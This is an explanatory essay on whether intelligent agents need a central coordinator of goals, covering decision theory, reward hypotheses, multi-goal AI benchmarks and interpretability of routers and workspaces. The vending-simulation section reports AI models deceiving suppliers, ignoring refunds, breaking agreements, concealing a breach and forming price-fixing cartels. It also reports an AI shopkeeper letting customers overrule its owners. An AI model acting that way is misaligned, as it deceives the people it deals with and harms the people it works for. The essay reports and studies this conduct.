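The theorem takes the agent's preferences as given and derives the numbers from them, so it can't show how the agent arrived at those preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some decision theorists think utility corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire, while others treat it as a convenient way to represent preferences. A soap bubble has the smallest surface area that can enclose its air, although no part of the bubble measures area. Similarly, the household robot whose modules bid for its arms might meet all four conditions, and an engineer could then write down its utility function even though no part of the robot contains it. A robot with a scheduler might break the conditions, for instance if its priorities depended on which module reported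 first. So whether an agent's choices are consistent is not evidence for or against a central coordinator.

### Paying to go round in circles

The usual argument for transitivity is the *money pump*. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A and a trader offers C, it pays a penny to swap. It pays another penny to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again but is three pence poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

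Even if each module is consistent, the group can have the same problem when the modules vote. Suppose the robot's three modules each rank the places where it could spend the next ten minutes.

| Module | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | stove | sofa | phone |
| Nursing | sofa | phone | stove |
| Telephone | phone | stove | sofa |

Two of the three prefer the stove to the sofa, two prefer the sofa to the phone, and two prefer the phone to the stove. A robot that decided every move by majority vote could walk between them all evening without starting any of the tasks. The Marquis de Condorcet described such voting cycles in 1785.

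This argument counts only against majority voting, so it doesn't show that one part must be in charge. If the modules bid instead, and the stove gets 4, the sofa 7 and the phone 5, the bids can't form a circle, because numbers are ordered. The robot then goes to the sofa and stays there until the bids change.

The harm done by inconsistency is also easy to exaggerate. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) discusses the parallel argument about beliefs, in which a clever bookmaker arranges bets that are certain to lose money for anyone whose probabilities are inconsistent. He notes that an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that never bets, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are. Similarly, an agent with circular preferences can do well if nobody offers it the right swaps in the right order, though the voting robot would waste its evening even without such offers.

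### Two jobs and no answer

Completeness is harder to defend than transitivity. Suppose the employer is calling about a change of job. The parent can compare jobs by pay and leisure, each scored from 0 to 10.

| Job | Pay | Leisure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| A-minus | 5 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 8 |

The parent prefers A to A-minus, which has the same pay and less leisure, but has no preference between B and either of the others. Someone who was indifferent between A and B would have to prefer B to A-minus, because A is better than A-minus. So the parent is unable to rank B against either option, which is different from being indifferent.

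Many philosophers see nothing irrational in this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that, in their view, rationality restricts the judgements people make but doesn't require them to judge everything. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that a person could fill in the missing preferences without breaking the other rules. The parent passes this test because B could go at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. An agent with circular preferences fails it because no ranking can fit all the preferences the agent already has.

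Still, the parent can give up leisure and get nothing in return. Suppose the parent has A and the employer offers B. The parent has no preference between them, so may as well accept. The employer then offers A-minus in place of B, and again the parent may as well accept. The parent now has the same pay as at the start but less leisure, even though neither swap was a mistake on its own.

The parent can avoid the loss by never taking an option that is worse than one already given up. After giving up A, the parent can keep B but can't move on to A-minus. Oddly, someone who has always had B may accept A-minus, so two people with the same job and the same tastes should treat the same offer differently. But following the rule only requires remembering past options and checking new ones against them, not deciding how much leisure a unit of pay is worth. Any part of a mind that could read the memory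 could do the check.

### A committee with vetoes

In the 2019 post *Why Subagents?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth showed how preferences with gaps could come from several agents inside one system. The parent's choices, for example, could come from a committee of two. One member cares only about pay and the other only about leisure, and each can veto any change that leaves it worse off. The pay member vetoes a move from A to B, and the leisure member vetoes a move from B to A or A-minus. Both allow a move from A-minus to A. These are exactly the parent's preferences, although each member has a complete ranking and the committee has none.

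Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any non-circular preferences if there are finitely many options and none involves risk. The *order dimension* of the preferences is the smallest number of members such a committee can have. For the preferences among the three jobs, it is two.

Economists have proved similar results for risky choices. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok dropped completeness but kept the other conditions, with a suitable form of continuity. They showed that the agent's preferences then correspond to a set of utility functions. The agent likes one lottery at least as much as another when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility. If the functions disagree about which lottery is better, the agent doesn't rank the two.

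Wentworth's main example of such a system is a financial market. Each trader accepts only deals that leave him no worse off. Outsiders can't pump money out of the market, but it has no utility function of its own, because which deals go through depends on which traders are rich, and that depends on earlier deals. He suggests that people, too, behave roughly like a committee whose members keep negotiating. That may be true, but his proof is no better evidence that the mind contains actual committee members than von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof is that it contains an actual utility function.

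A committee with vetoes would also be poor at settling conflicts between goals. It favours whatever the system is already doing, so if the cooking member can veto leaving the stove, the man with the omelette stays in the burning house. The vetoes also wouldn't help when no option is the status quo, as when the parent is out of work and has offers of both A and B.

### A bargain between the members

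Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit a colleague, Nate Soares, with persuading him that the members of such a committee would do better to make a deal. Their example is two people choosing a pizza, but the same reasoning applies to the three jobs.

Suppose the parent has A-minus and can reach A only by first moving to B. The pay member vetoes the move to B, so the parent stays in A-minus, even though both members would accept A. Suppose instead that the pay member agrees to the move from A-minus to B, and in return the leisure member agrees to the move from B to A. Pay falls by 2 and then rises by 2, while leisure rises by 4 and then falls by 3. The leisure member ends up one unit better off, and the pay member is no worse off.

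If one kind of offer came much more often than the other, the parent might get stuck in B, and the pay member would regret signing the deal. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by letting chance decide whether each member gives way. With the right probabilities, the parent is as likely to end up in B as before, but more likely to end up in A and less likely to end up in A-minus. Once both members give way, the committee acts on a complete ranking, with A first, B second and A-minus last.

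The argument has several limits, most of which Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. It assumes that the members expect the same offers, and that they look ahead when they sign the deal but not when they vote on each swap. The deal also has to be binding, or the leisure member could enjoy B and then use its veto. A defender of the central coordinator could argue that enforcing the deal requires something above the members. But Wentworth and Lorell note that a designer or evolution could shape the preferences beforehand, in which case the members would follow the new rule without enforcement.

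If they are right, a rational system faces some pressure to end up with a single ranking. This gives the thesis only limited support, because the ranking in this example came from a bargain between two members, neither of whom held it or imposed it on the other.

### Is one reward enough?

AI researchers have had a similar dispute about *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a number called its reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward. For example, a system might get a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect them really well, it might have to recognise pebbles, find its way to beaches, understand the tides and persuade people to help. Silver and colleagues hold that a single number can also represent a weighted combination of conflicting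 goals.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighting goals and adding them up rules out some sensible choices. Suppose the parent has three plans for the evening. Spending it all on dinner scores 10 for dinner and 0 for the child. Spending it all on the child scores 0 and 10. Dividing the time scores 4 and 4, because switching is inefficient. With equal weights, the plans score 5, 5 and 4. Any other weights raise one of the first two plans above 5 and leave the divided evening at 4, so it never scores highest. But a parent who thought that neither dinner nor the child should be completely neglected would choose it.

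This is a good objection to weighted sums, but there are other ways to combine two scores into a single number. Multiplying them gives 0, 0 and 16, which ranks the divided evening first.

Vamplew and colleagues raise a harder case, *lexicographic* preferences, which put one goal absolutely first and use the others only to break ties. A parent who put the child's safety first in this way would give up any dinner, however good, to avoid the smallest extra risk to the child. No mixture of good and bad outcomes would then balance exactly, so continuity fails and no utility function can represent the preferences. But probably few parents have such preferences, since lighting the stove to cook dinner adds a small risk and parents do it anyway.

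They also argue from biology. Evolution selects only for successful reproduction, but it has produced animals with many separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Part of the prefrontal cortex may represent the value of different things on a common scale, but their relative values keep changing, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. A defender of the single reward can accept all this, because one function can assign food a higher value when the animal is hungry, as long as hunger is among its inputs.

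The better reasons for keeping the scores separate are practical. A system that has learned about each goal separately can adapt quickly when its owner's priorities change, and it can report which trade-off led to a bad result. But Vamplew and colleagues accept that a system with several rewards still has to make decisions based on them. Their design makes arbitration between goals easier to see and correct, but doesn't remove the need for it.

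Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when one number is enough. If a system's goals meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, a single reward can express them, provided that the reward at each step may depend on everything that has happened so far. Engineers usually want something simpler, a reward that depends only on the latest step. For that, the goals must meet a fifth condition, which makes it possible to write the value of any sequence of events as

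u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Here t is the first step, h is everything after it, r(t) is the reward for t, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much h counts. The earlier *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) contains a related result, that simply adding up rewards is enough only if the preferences also satisfy an additivity condition.

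Some goals break the fifth condition. For example, giving the child a painkiller is good if the last dose was six hours ago and dangerous if it was ten minutes ago. A reward that depends only on the current step would be the same in both cases. The engineer can fix this by making the reward also depend on the time since the last dose.

Goals with limits are a more serious problem. Suppose a robot is told to cook the best dinner it can while keeping the chance of a burn to no more than 1%. Frying carries a 2% chance and making toast carries none, so the robot makes toast. Now suppose it first tosses a coin and orders a takeaway if the coin lands heads. Planning to fry on tails carries only a 1% overall chance of a burn, so the robot now prefers frying to toast. Adding the same chance of a takeaway to both plans has reversed its preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues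 use a similar example to show that such limits can also violate continuity.

So one reward is enough for goals that already meet the theorem's conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that relying on a single reward rules out goals that can't be compared or have no common measure, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing what an agent wants. Bowling and colleagues also allow the preferences to belong to the designer, who then settles the trade-offs in advance, as does whoever specifies one of Legg and Hutter's environments.

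### Counting sand

The argument for a coordinator assumes that an intelligent system has many goals, but such a system might need only one *final goal*, something it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom imagines a highly intelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals, and argues that almost any level of it could be combined with almost any final goal.

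The sand-counter still has to stay in working order, obtain energy and improve its equipment, and it has to coordinate these subgoals because they compete for its time. Suppose it has 100 hours and can count a million grains an hour. If it spends the first 20 hours building a sensor that doubles its speed, it will count 160 million grains instead of 100 million. It should therefore build the sensor before it starts counting, even though counting is its only final goal.

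The machine doesn't share the parent's difficulty in comparing goals. Each of its subgoals matters only because of the grains it adds, so grains serve as a common unit for energy, repairs and sensors. The parent has no such unit for comparing a feverish child with a job. A system with a single final goal therefore still has plenty of selection and combination to do, but arbitration becomes largely a matter of calculation, which may be very hard.

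Having other goals also gives an agent a reason to stop working on one. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep counting and testing them, because each check slightly raises the chance that it has succeeded and it has no other goal to pursue. A parent who has checked that the stove is off stops checking because they also want to sit with their child.

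Whether the sand-counter is intelligent depends on what "intelligent" means, but it is clearly not very human-like. Hasselberger and Lott would probably see it as a far more capable version of the man with the omelette.

### People break the rules

People don't meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions either. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a version of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. They asked 72 people to choose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. 82% took the certain sum. The same people then chose between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, and 83% chose the larger prize.

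The two problems differ only in what both options offer with a 66% chance, which is 2,400 in the first problem and nothing in the second. Independence requires people to ignore a part that both options share, so anyone who took the certain sum in the first problem should have taken the 34% chance in the second. Most people took the certain sum but rejected the 34% chance. Some philosophers think this is reasonable, because a guaranteed sum has an appeal that the expected utility formula leaves out.

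The evidence that people have circular preferences is weaker. In 1969 Tversky offered people gambles in which the prize fell in small steps from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Between neighbouring gambles, some people chose the bigger prize, because the chances looked almost the same. Between the first and last gambles, they chose the better chance, so their preferences formed a circle. But Tversky had picked his eight participants because they seemed likely to choose this way. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed his data and concluded that transitive preferences that vary from one occasion to the next could explain most of it.

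Bowling and colleagues answer that people may pursue their goals inconsistently even if the goals are consistent. This is possible. For example, someone who wants to be healthy may still eat a second pudding. But the reply makes it hard to test whether people have one ranking, since any inconsistent choice could count as a slip.

Patients with ventromedial damage contradicted themselves about colours, which suggests that a healthy brain does something to keep choices fairly consistent. If this region does represent values in a common currency, that is the closest thing to a single ranking yet found in the brain. But parts of the brain competing as in an auction would also need a common currency, so finding one wouldn't show that one part is in charge. And since most people fail Allais's test, a machine could make decisions as humans do without a consistent ranking of its goals.

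## How well do today's AI systems pursue several goals at once?

Unlike Deep Blue, a single language model of 2026 can summarise an article, write a program, prove a theorem and play a decent game of chess. It is still unclear how well such a model can use these skills for many goals at once.

### One model, many tasks

In July 2025, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote proofs good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied for first place on both the company's general ability index and its coding index. AI systems also now routinely write far better summaries than Luhn's 1958 program did.

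General models are still much weaker at chess than specialised engines. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several models play 32 games each against engines of known strength. On the chess website Lichess's rating scale, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071, while the median grandmaster is rated 2730. A typical grandmaster should therefore take about 95% of the points against Gemini, since the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>), where d is the difference in ratings. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, is rated roughly 3600 on lists that compare engines with one another. Those lists use a different scale from Lichess, but the difference is too small to account for the gap between Stockfish and the models.

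A public leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, shows a similar pattern with newer models. In November 2026 its best language model was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, rated 2243 after only 13 games. Astra was rated 1996 after 61 games. The chess engine eubos, whose rating the leaderboard fixes at 2357 as a reference point, had won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other. These ratings depend a lot on the test conditions, since GPT-5.6 Sol gets only 1587 on the leaderboard. But the models have clearly improved. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier generation, and the strongest model reached about 758 on that paper's scale.

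Bhaskar and colleagues came much closer to a grandmaster, with a rating of 2697, by connecting a chess network to a small language model. The language model converts the network's internal signals into a move and an explanation. This system combines the two models very directly, but it only has to do so for chess.

So a general model now plays like a strong club player, and step 1 of the argument still holds, because a single-task machine plays far better. But nobody asks the model to play chess while it does something else. For the leaderboard, it gets a position and returns a move, just as it gets one problem at a time in a test of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

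### Long tasks with one goal

Several of the best-known measures of AI progress use long or unfamiliar tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. As of May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

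A programming task of that length takes a lot of selection and combination. The model has to choose when to write code, when to test it and when to read the documentation, and use what it learns from each activity in the others. But the evaluator usually has one criterion of success, such as whether the program works, so the model rarely has to give up part of one goal for another.

ARC-AGI-3 places a model in small games without instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the aim by playing. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the games. Willison (2026) gives the more widely quoted score of 99.9% in *GPT-6 Astra*, but Astra achieved it with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long history of moves.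 Only the lower score can be fairly compared with other models' scores. Working out an unstated aim is close to the ability to make a vague goal concrete, which Hasselberger and Lott describe, although each game has only one aim to find.

OSWorld 2.0, another test from 2026, gives agents long computer tasks. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups it with tests that lengthen the work towards a defined goal. It contrasts these with tests that simulate a period of time, in which costs mount and conditions change whether or not the agent acts. The parent's evening resembles the second kind, because the sauce keeps cooking while the parent is on the phone.

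### A vending machine for a year

The most developed tests of this second kind put a model in charge of a business. The model has to keep stock on the shelves, set prices, deal with suppliers and customers, and avoid running out of cash. Time or money spent on one of these tasks is often unavailable for another.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a single simulated vending machine to run. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business well in its best run, but in its shortest run it couldn't stock the machine, searched for a nonexistent support team, and sent an email with the subject line "URGENT: Critical Business Failure Imminent". It then announced that the business had closed and complained when the fees kept coming. The good run suggests that the model had most of the skills it needed. It failed because it couldn't get back to running the business after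 one thing went wrong.

Newer models rarely collapse like this, but they still earn much less than they could. In *Vending-Bench 2*, from Backlund and Petersson's company Andon Labs, a model runs the machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. The test adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. In September 2026 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance. People who took the test might do worse, because the figure is an estimate of what is possible.

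### Twenty machines and a formula

Shi and colleagues' AutoVend measures how well each model does the separate jobs, which gives a better idea of what went wrong than a final balance alone. One model runs 20 vending machines in factories, offices, shops, homes and campuses for 180 simulated days, aiming to finish with as much as possible in cash and unexpired stock. It starts with 40,000 yuan and can choose from 1,372 products. Orders take about three days to reach a shared warehouse, and moving stock from there to a machine costs 35 yuan per visit. Products expire after 30 or 90 days, and the model is fined 1,000 yuan for each expired item it sells.

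Shi and colleagues compared five models with a simple program based on textbook rules for managing stock. The program estimates demand from the past 30 days, restocks every week, and tests small price changes. Its central rule balances the risk of running out against the risk of waste. Suppose one more carton of milk would earn 3 yuan if it sold and lose 1 yuan if it expired. If the chance of selling it is p, the expected gain is 3p − (1 − p) yuan, which is positive when p is above 25%. So the program should keep adding cartons until the chance of selling the next one falls to 25%.

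| Operator | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Stock wasted | Profit lost through pricing (yuan per machine per day) | Shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | 30.18 | 89% |
| Textbook program | 211 | 0.17% | 4.32 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% | 2.45 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 4.22 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 1.32 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% | 3.29 | 42% |

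All five models made money, but four did worse than the program. Any of them could probably have stated the rule about milk if asked.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, lost the least through pricing and made the most daily profit for each yuan tied up in stock, yet it finished second from last. Its machines were empty on a quarter of the days, often while the products were in the warehouse. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best result despite having by far the worst pricing. This looks like good evidence for step 3 of the argument, that doing the separate jobs well doesn't guarantee doing them well together.

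This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of these measures reward doing very little. An empty machine wastes no stock, and Shi and colleagues measured the pricing loss only for products in stock. Sonnet also chose the least suitable range of products of any model, so it lacked a skill as well as coordination. The comparison rests on three runs per model in a single simulated world, where Shi and colleagues had to assume how customers respond to prices.

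GPT-6.1 Sol didn't coordinate its sites perfectly either. Shi and colleagues calculated how much better it could have done just by moving its existing product ranges between sites. It fell about 7% short of the best arrangement, while the textbook program fell less than 3% short.

### Typical failures

The records of individual AutoVend runs show what goes wrong. On one campus, DeepSeek's model spent 35 yuan sending someone to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous visit. The machine did have room for the items, but adding them wasn't worth the trip. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in five weeks because some of them were running low. Other products in the bundle weren't selling at all, and the model ordered 80 more units of one of them when the warehouse already held 2,158.

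Corrections didn't always last. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when only three units remained. It fixed the mistake by sending the three units to one site, but five days later it tried the same four impossible deliveries again. Shi and colleagues present such cases as illustrations and don't estimate how common they are. They also found that assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning in 13 of the 15 runs, although changes in weather or season might explain some of the slowdown.

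A model that stops applying a correction behaves like Shallice and Burgess's patients, who could form an intention but didn't act on it later unless something reminded them, but the causes differ. The patients had brain injuries, whereas a model in a long simulation can work with only a limited amount of text at once. AutoVend gives each model a notebook that remains available when older text drops out, but the model still has to write down the right things and check them at the right time.

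### Goals that money leaves out

In both vending tests, as with Bostrom's sand-counter, all the subgoals serve one final goal, so a formula can resolve the conflict between avoiding empty shelves and avoiding waste.

The simulations do contain harder conflicts, because a shopkeeper can often make more money by treating people badly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes tests in which Opus 5 invented rival bids to get better terms from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. In a version of the simulation with several competing models, Andon Labs counted eleven agreements broken by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Opus 5 didn't disclose for a week that it had broken an agreement with Kimi K3.

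Other versions of Claude have balanced profit and good behavior differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but made less money. The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had gone back to deceptive bargaining, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations. The two models differ in many other ways, so these results don't show that Opus 4.8 made less money because it was more honest.

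It's also unclear whether these models arbitrated badly between profit and fair dealing. The instructions for Vending-Bench 2 tell a model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, which could reasonably be read as putting profit first. A person given the same instructions for a computer game might also lie to imaginary suppliers. To test arbitration properly, the instructions would have to give the model reason to care about both goals without ranking one above the other.

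### Real shops

Real customers add pressures that simulations leave out. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran it for about a month. It managed stock, set prices and was supposed to avoid bankruptcy.

Anthropic's AI-run shop lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* recounts how employees talked Claudius, the AI running it, into selling tungsten cubes for next to nothing. Nobody had told Claudius to put pleasing a customer ahead of staying solvent, but in practice it did. It gave more weight to the customer asking for a discount in the conversation than to the bank balance, which it had to look up.

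In the second phase, Anthropic used more capable models and new tools, such as customer-tracking software, and expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, but because the models and tools changed together, it's hard to tell how much each contributed. Customers could still manipulate the system. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how *Wall Street Journal* reporters got one of these machines to give away its entire stock.

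For its next, larger experiment, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, chose the products, commissioned the decoration and hired two people. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna got everything else ready for the opening but scheduled nobody to work that day, and had to find someone at the last minute.

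In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written its own lateness policy but lost track of it and needed a reminder. By September a visiting reporter found the shop without customers and losing money fast. These failures are the same kind as GLM's repeated deliveries, and they happened in a system that could plan, write, negotiate and hire.

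The shop is a single case, with nothing to compare it to. Many new shops lose money under human managers, especially at that rent, and people at Andon Labs helped with the lease and the permits. The missing staff and the lost policy are better evidence than the losses, because a competent human manager probably wouldn't make either mistake.

### Many instructions, and conflicting ones

Shorter tests can separate some of these difficulties. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Daniel Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked twenty models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500 words, the best model included about 68% of them, and models tended to favour instructions early in the list. Newer models may well do better, but even a model that follows each instruction 99% of the time will follow all of a hundred instructions only about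 37% of the time, if failures are independent.

This resembles Duncan's finding that people neglect more rules when instructions are more complicated. But the 500 words don't conflict with each other, since a long enough report can include them all.

Other tests use conflicting instructions. Developers usually want a model to follow their own instructions first, then the user's, and to treat instructions inside documents only as information. In 2025 Zhihan Zhang and colleagues tested whether models follow this order, using 3,538 examples, some of which set a lower-ranking instruction against a higher one. Every model did much worse when instructions conflicted, and the best open model (one that anyone can download) resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. Claudius made a similar mistake when it let its customers overrule its owners.

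Still, these tests measure only whether a model applies a ranking that someone else supplied, not whether it could settle a conflict between two instructions of equal rank, such as a parent's requests to have dinner ready by seven and to stay with the child.

### Tests from psychology

Researchers have also tested language models on tasks psychologists use to study executive functions. In 2025, Guangfu Hao and colleagues gave three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. When the cards were described in words and the models were told to reason step by step, they switched between sorting rules about as well as people, or better. The models often did much worse when they were shown pictures of the cards or weren't told to reason step by step. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, gave the later GPT-5 no credit for this ability. Because the results depend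 so much on the test's format, they are a poor guide to how a model would handle a task such as cooking.

Even if the results were stable, the card-sorting test would be the wrong one to rely on, because some patients with frontal damage pass it and still fail at errands. A version of the Six Elements Test for language models would be closer to the parent's evening.

Better tests may be coming. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with people on ten mental abilities. One is executive functions, which the framework divides into planning, inhibition and cognitive flexibility. Researchers would give each system a broad set of tasks that it could not have seen in training, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and see where the system falls within the range of human scores.

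Google lists executive functions among the five abilities with the largest gaps in testing, and it launched a competition to design new tests for them. Researchers have measured models' chess strength to within a couple of hundred rating points, but they have no comparable measure of how well models decide when to stop playing.

### Whose goals are they?

The experimenters set every goal in these tests. Andon Labs told the models to make money, and Jaroslawicz and colleagues told them which words to include. A critic could therefore say that a model only carries out its users' wishes and never arbitrates between goals of its own. Montemayor, who thinks an intelligent agent must act to satisfy its own needs, would probably agree.

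But arbitration is the same work whoever sets the goals. People don't choose all their own goals either, since hunger comes from evolution and employers set deadlines. A nurse on a busy ward has been told to look after all her patients, but when three of them ring at once, she still has to decide whom to see first, and she can decide well or badly. A robot that took over the parent's evening would face the same sauce, fever and phone call, and people could judge its choices by the same results.

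The critic's better point is that users can supply the way to compare options as well as the goal. For example, "maximise your bank balance" tells the model what to pursue and how to judge everything else. If a user instead says "make dinner, look after my daughter and deal with my boss", the model has three goals and must decide for itself how to weigh them against each other. Only the second kind of instruction fully tests arbitration, and most of the experiments above are closer to the first.

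Users also leave out goals that they take for granted. Nobody had to tell Luna's human employees that a shop needs staff on its opening day. A parent would expect a household robot to notice if the child stopped answering, even if the only instruction was to make dinner. A model can sometimes fill such a gap by asking its user, whereas the parent has no one above them to ask. But the model has to notice the gap and decide whether the question is worth interrupting the user.

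## Where does coordination happen in AI systems?

Tests such as AutoVend measure how well an AI system coordinates its work, but they don't show where the coordination happens. It could happen inside a single model, in a component that engineers add for the purpose, or between several models working together. Engineers can investigate this more easily than neurologists can, because they can inspect the system, change one thing and run it again.

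### Routers and experts

Many of the largest language models contain *routers*, which sound like central coordinators. A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token in a series of layers. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many of the layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them, which saves computing power. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token.

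The model represents the token as a long list of numbers, and the router uses simple arithmetic on this list to give every expert a score. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router keeps the top two. A common method turns those two scores into weights of e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73, and e¹/(e² + e¹), or about 0.27. The layer then adds 0.73 times the first expert's output to 0.27 times the second's.

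Experts rarely specialize in subjects such as cooking or medicine. When the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model, it found that the router sent biology papers and philosophy papers to the experts in very similar proportions. The patterns it did find had more to do with form, such as the indentation in computer code. Developers also usually push the router to spread tokens fairly evenly so that no expert goes unused, whereas a good coordinator would divide its attention according to what each task needs.

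The router selects only which calculations to run. It may send the token "fever" to one pair of experts in one layer and a different pair in the next, and all of them contribute to the same prediction of the next token. Whether the model's output advises the parent to answer the phone depends on what the whole network computes, and a model without a router can produce the same advice.

### A store that nobody designed

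In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a better candidate, something like a global workspace that the company's Claude models had developed during training. They found it by looking for concepts that a model was ready to put into words, whether or not it did (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running list of numbers, which later layers read. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change to this list at one layer would change the list at the last layer, from which the model picks its next word. The answer differs from text to text, so they averaged it over a thousand texts:

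J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>.

Here h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the list at layer ℓ for token t, and h<sub>final,t′</sub> is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. Combining J<sub>ℓ</sub> with the model's usual way of turning its final list into words gives a pattern of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. When the pattern for "spider" is present, the model is more disposed to say "spider" at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for a table of such derivatives. Their term *J-space* refers to the part of the model's activity that a few of these patterns can combine to form.

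The researchers tested the lens on questions with a hidden step. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Using the lens, they found "spider" in the model's middle layers. When they replaced its pattern with the one for "ant" and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

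Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the matching answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, as expected if the model identifies the animal before the number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the swaps work only because the pattern for "spider" contains some of the pattern for "eight".

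The J-space accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but it has an outsized effect on this kind of reasoning. For a set of 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues identified the hidden step by a different method and divided its representation into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, and swapping the outside part did so in 28%. When they also stopped the outside part from affecting the J-space, the 28% fell to 6%.

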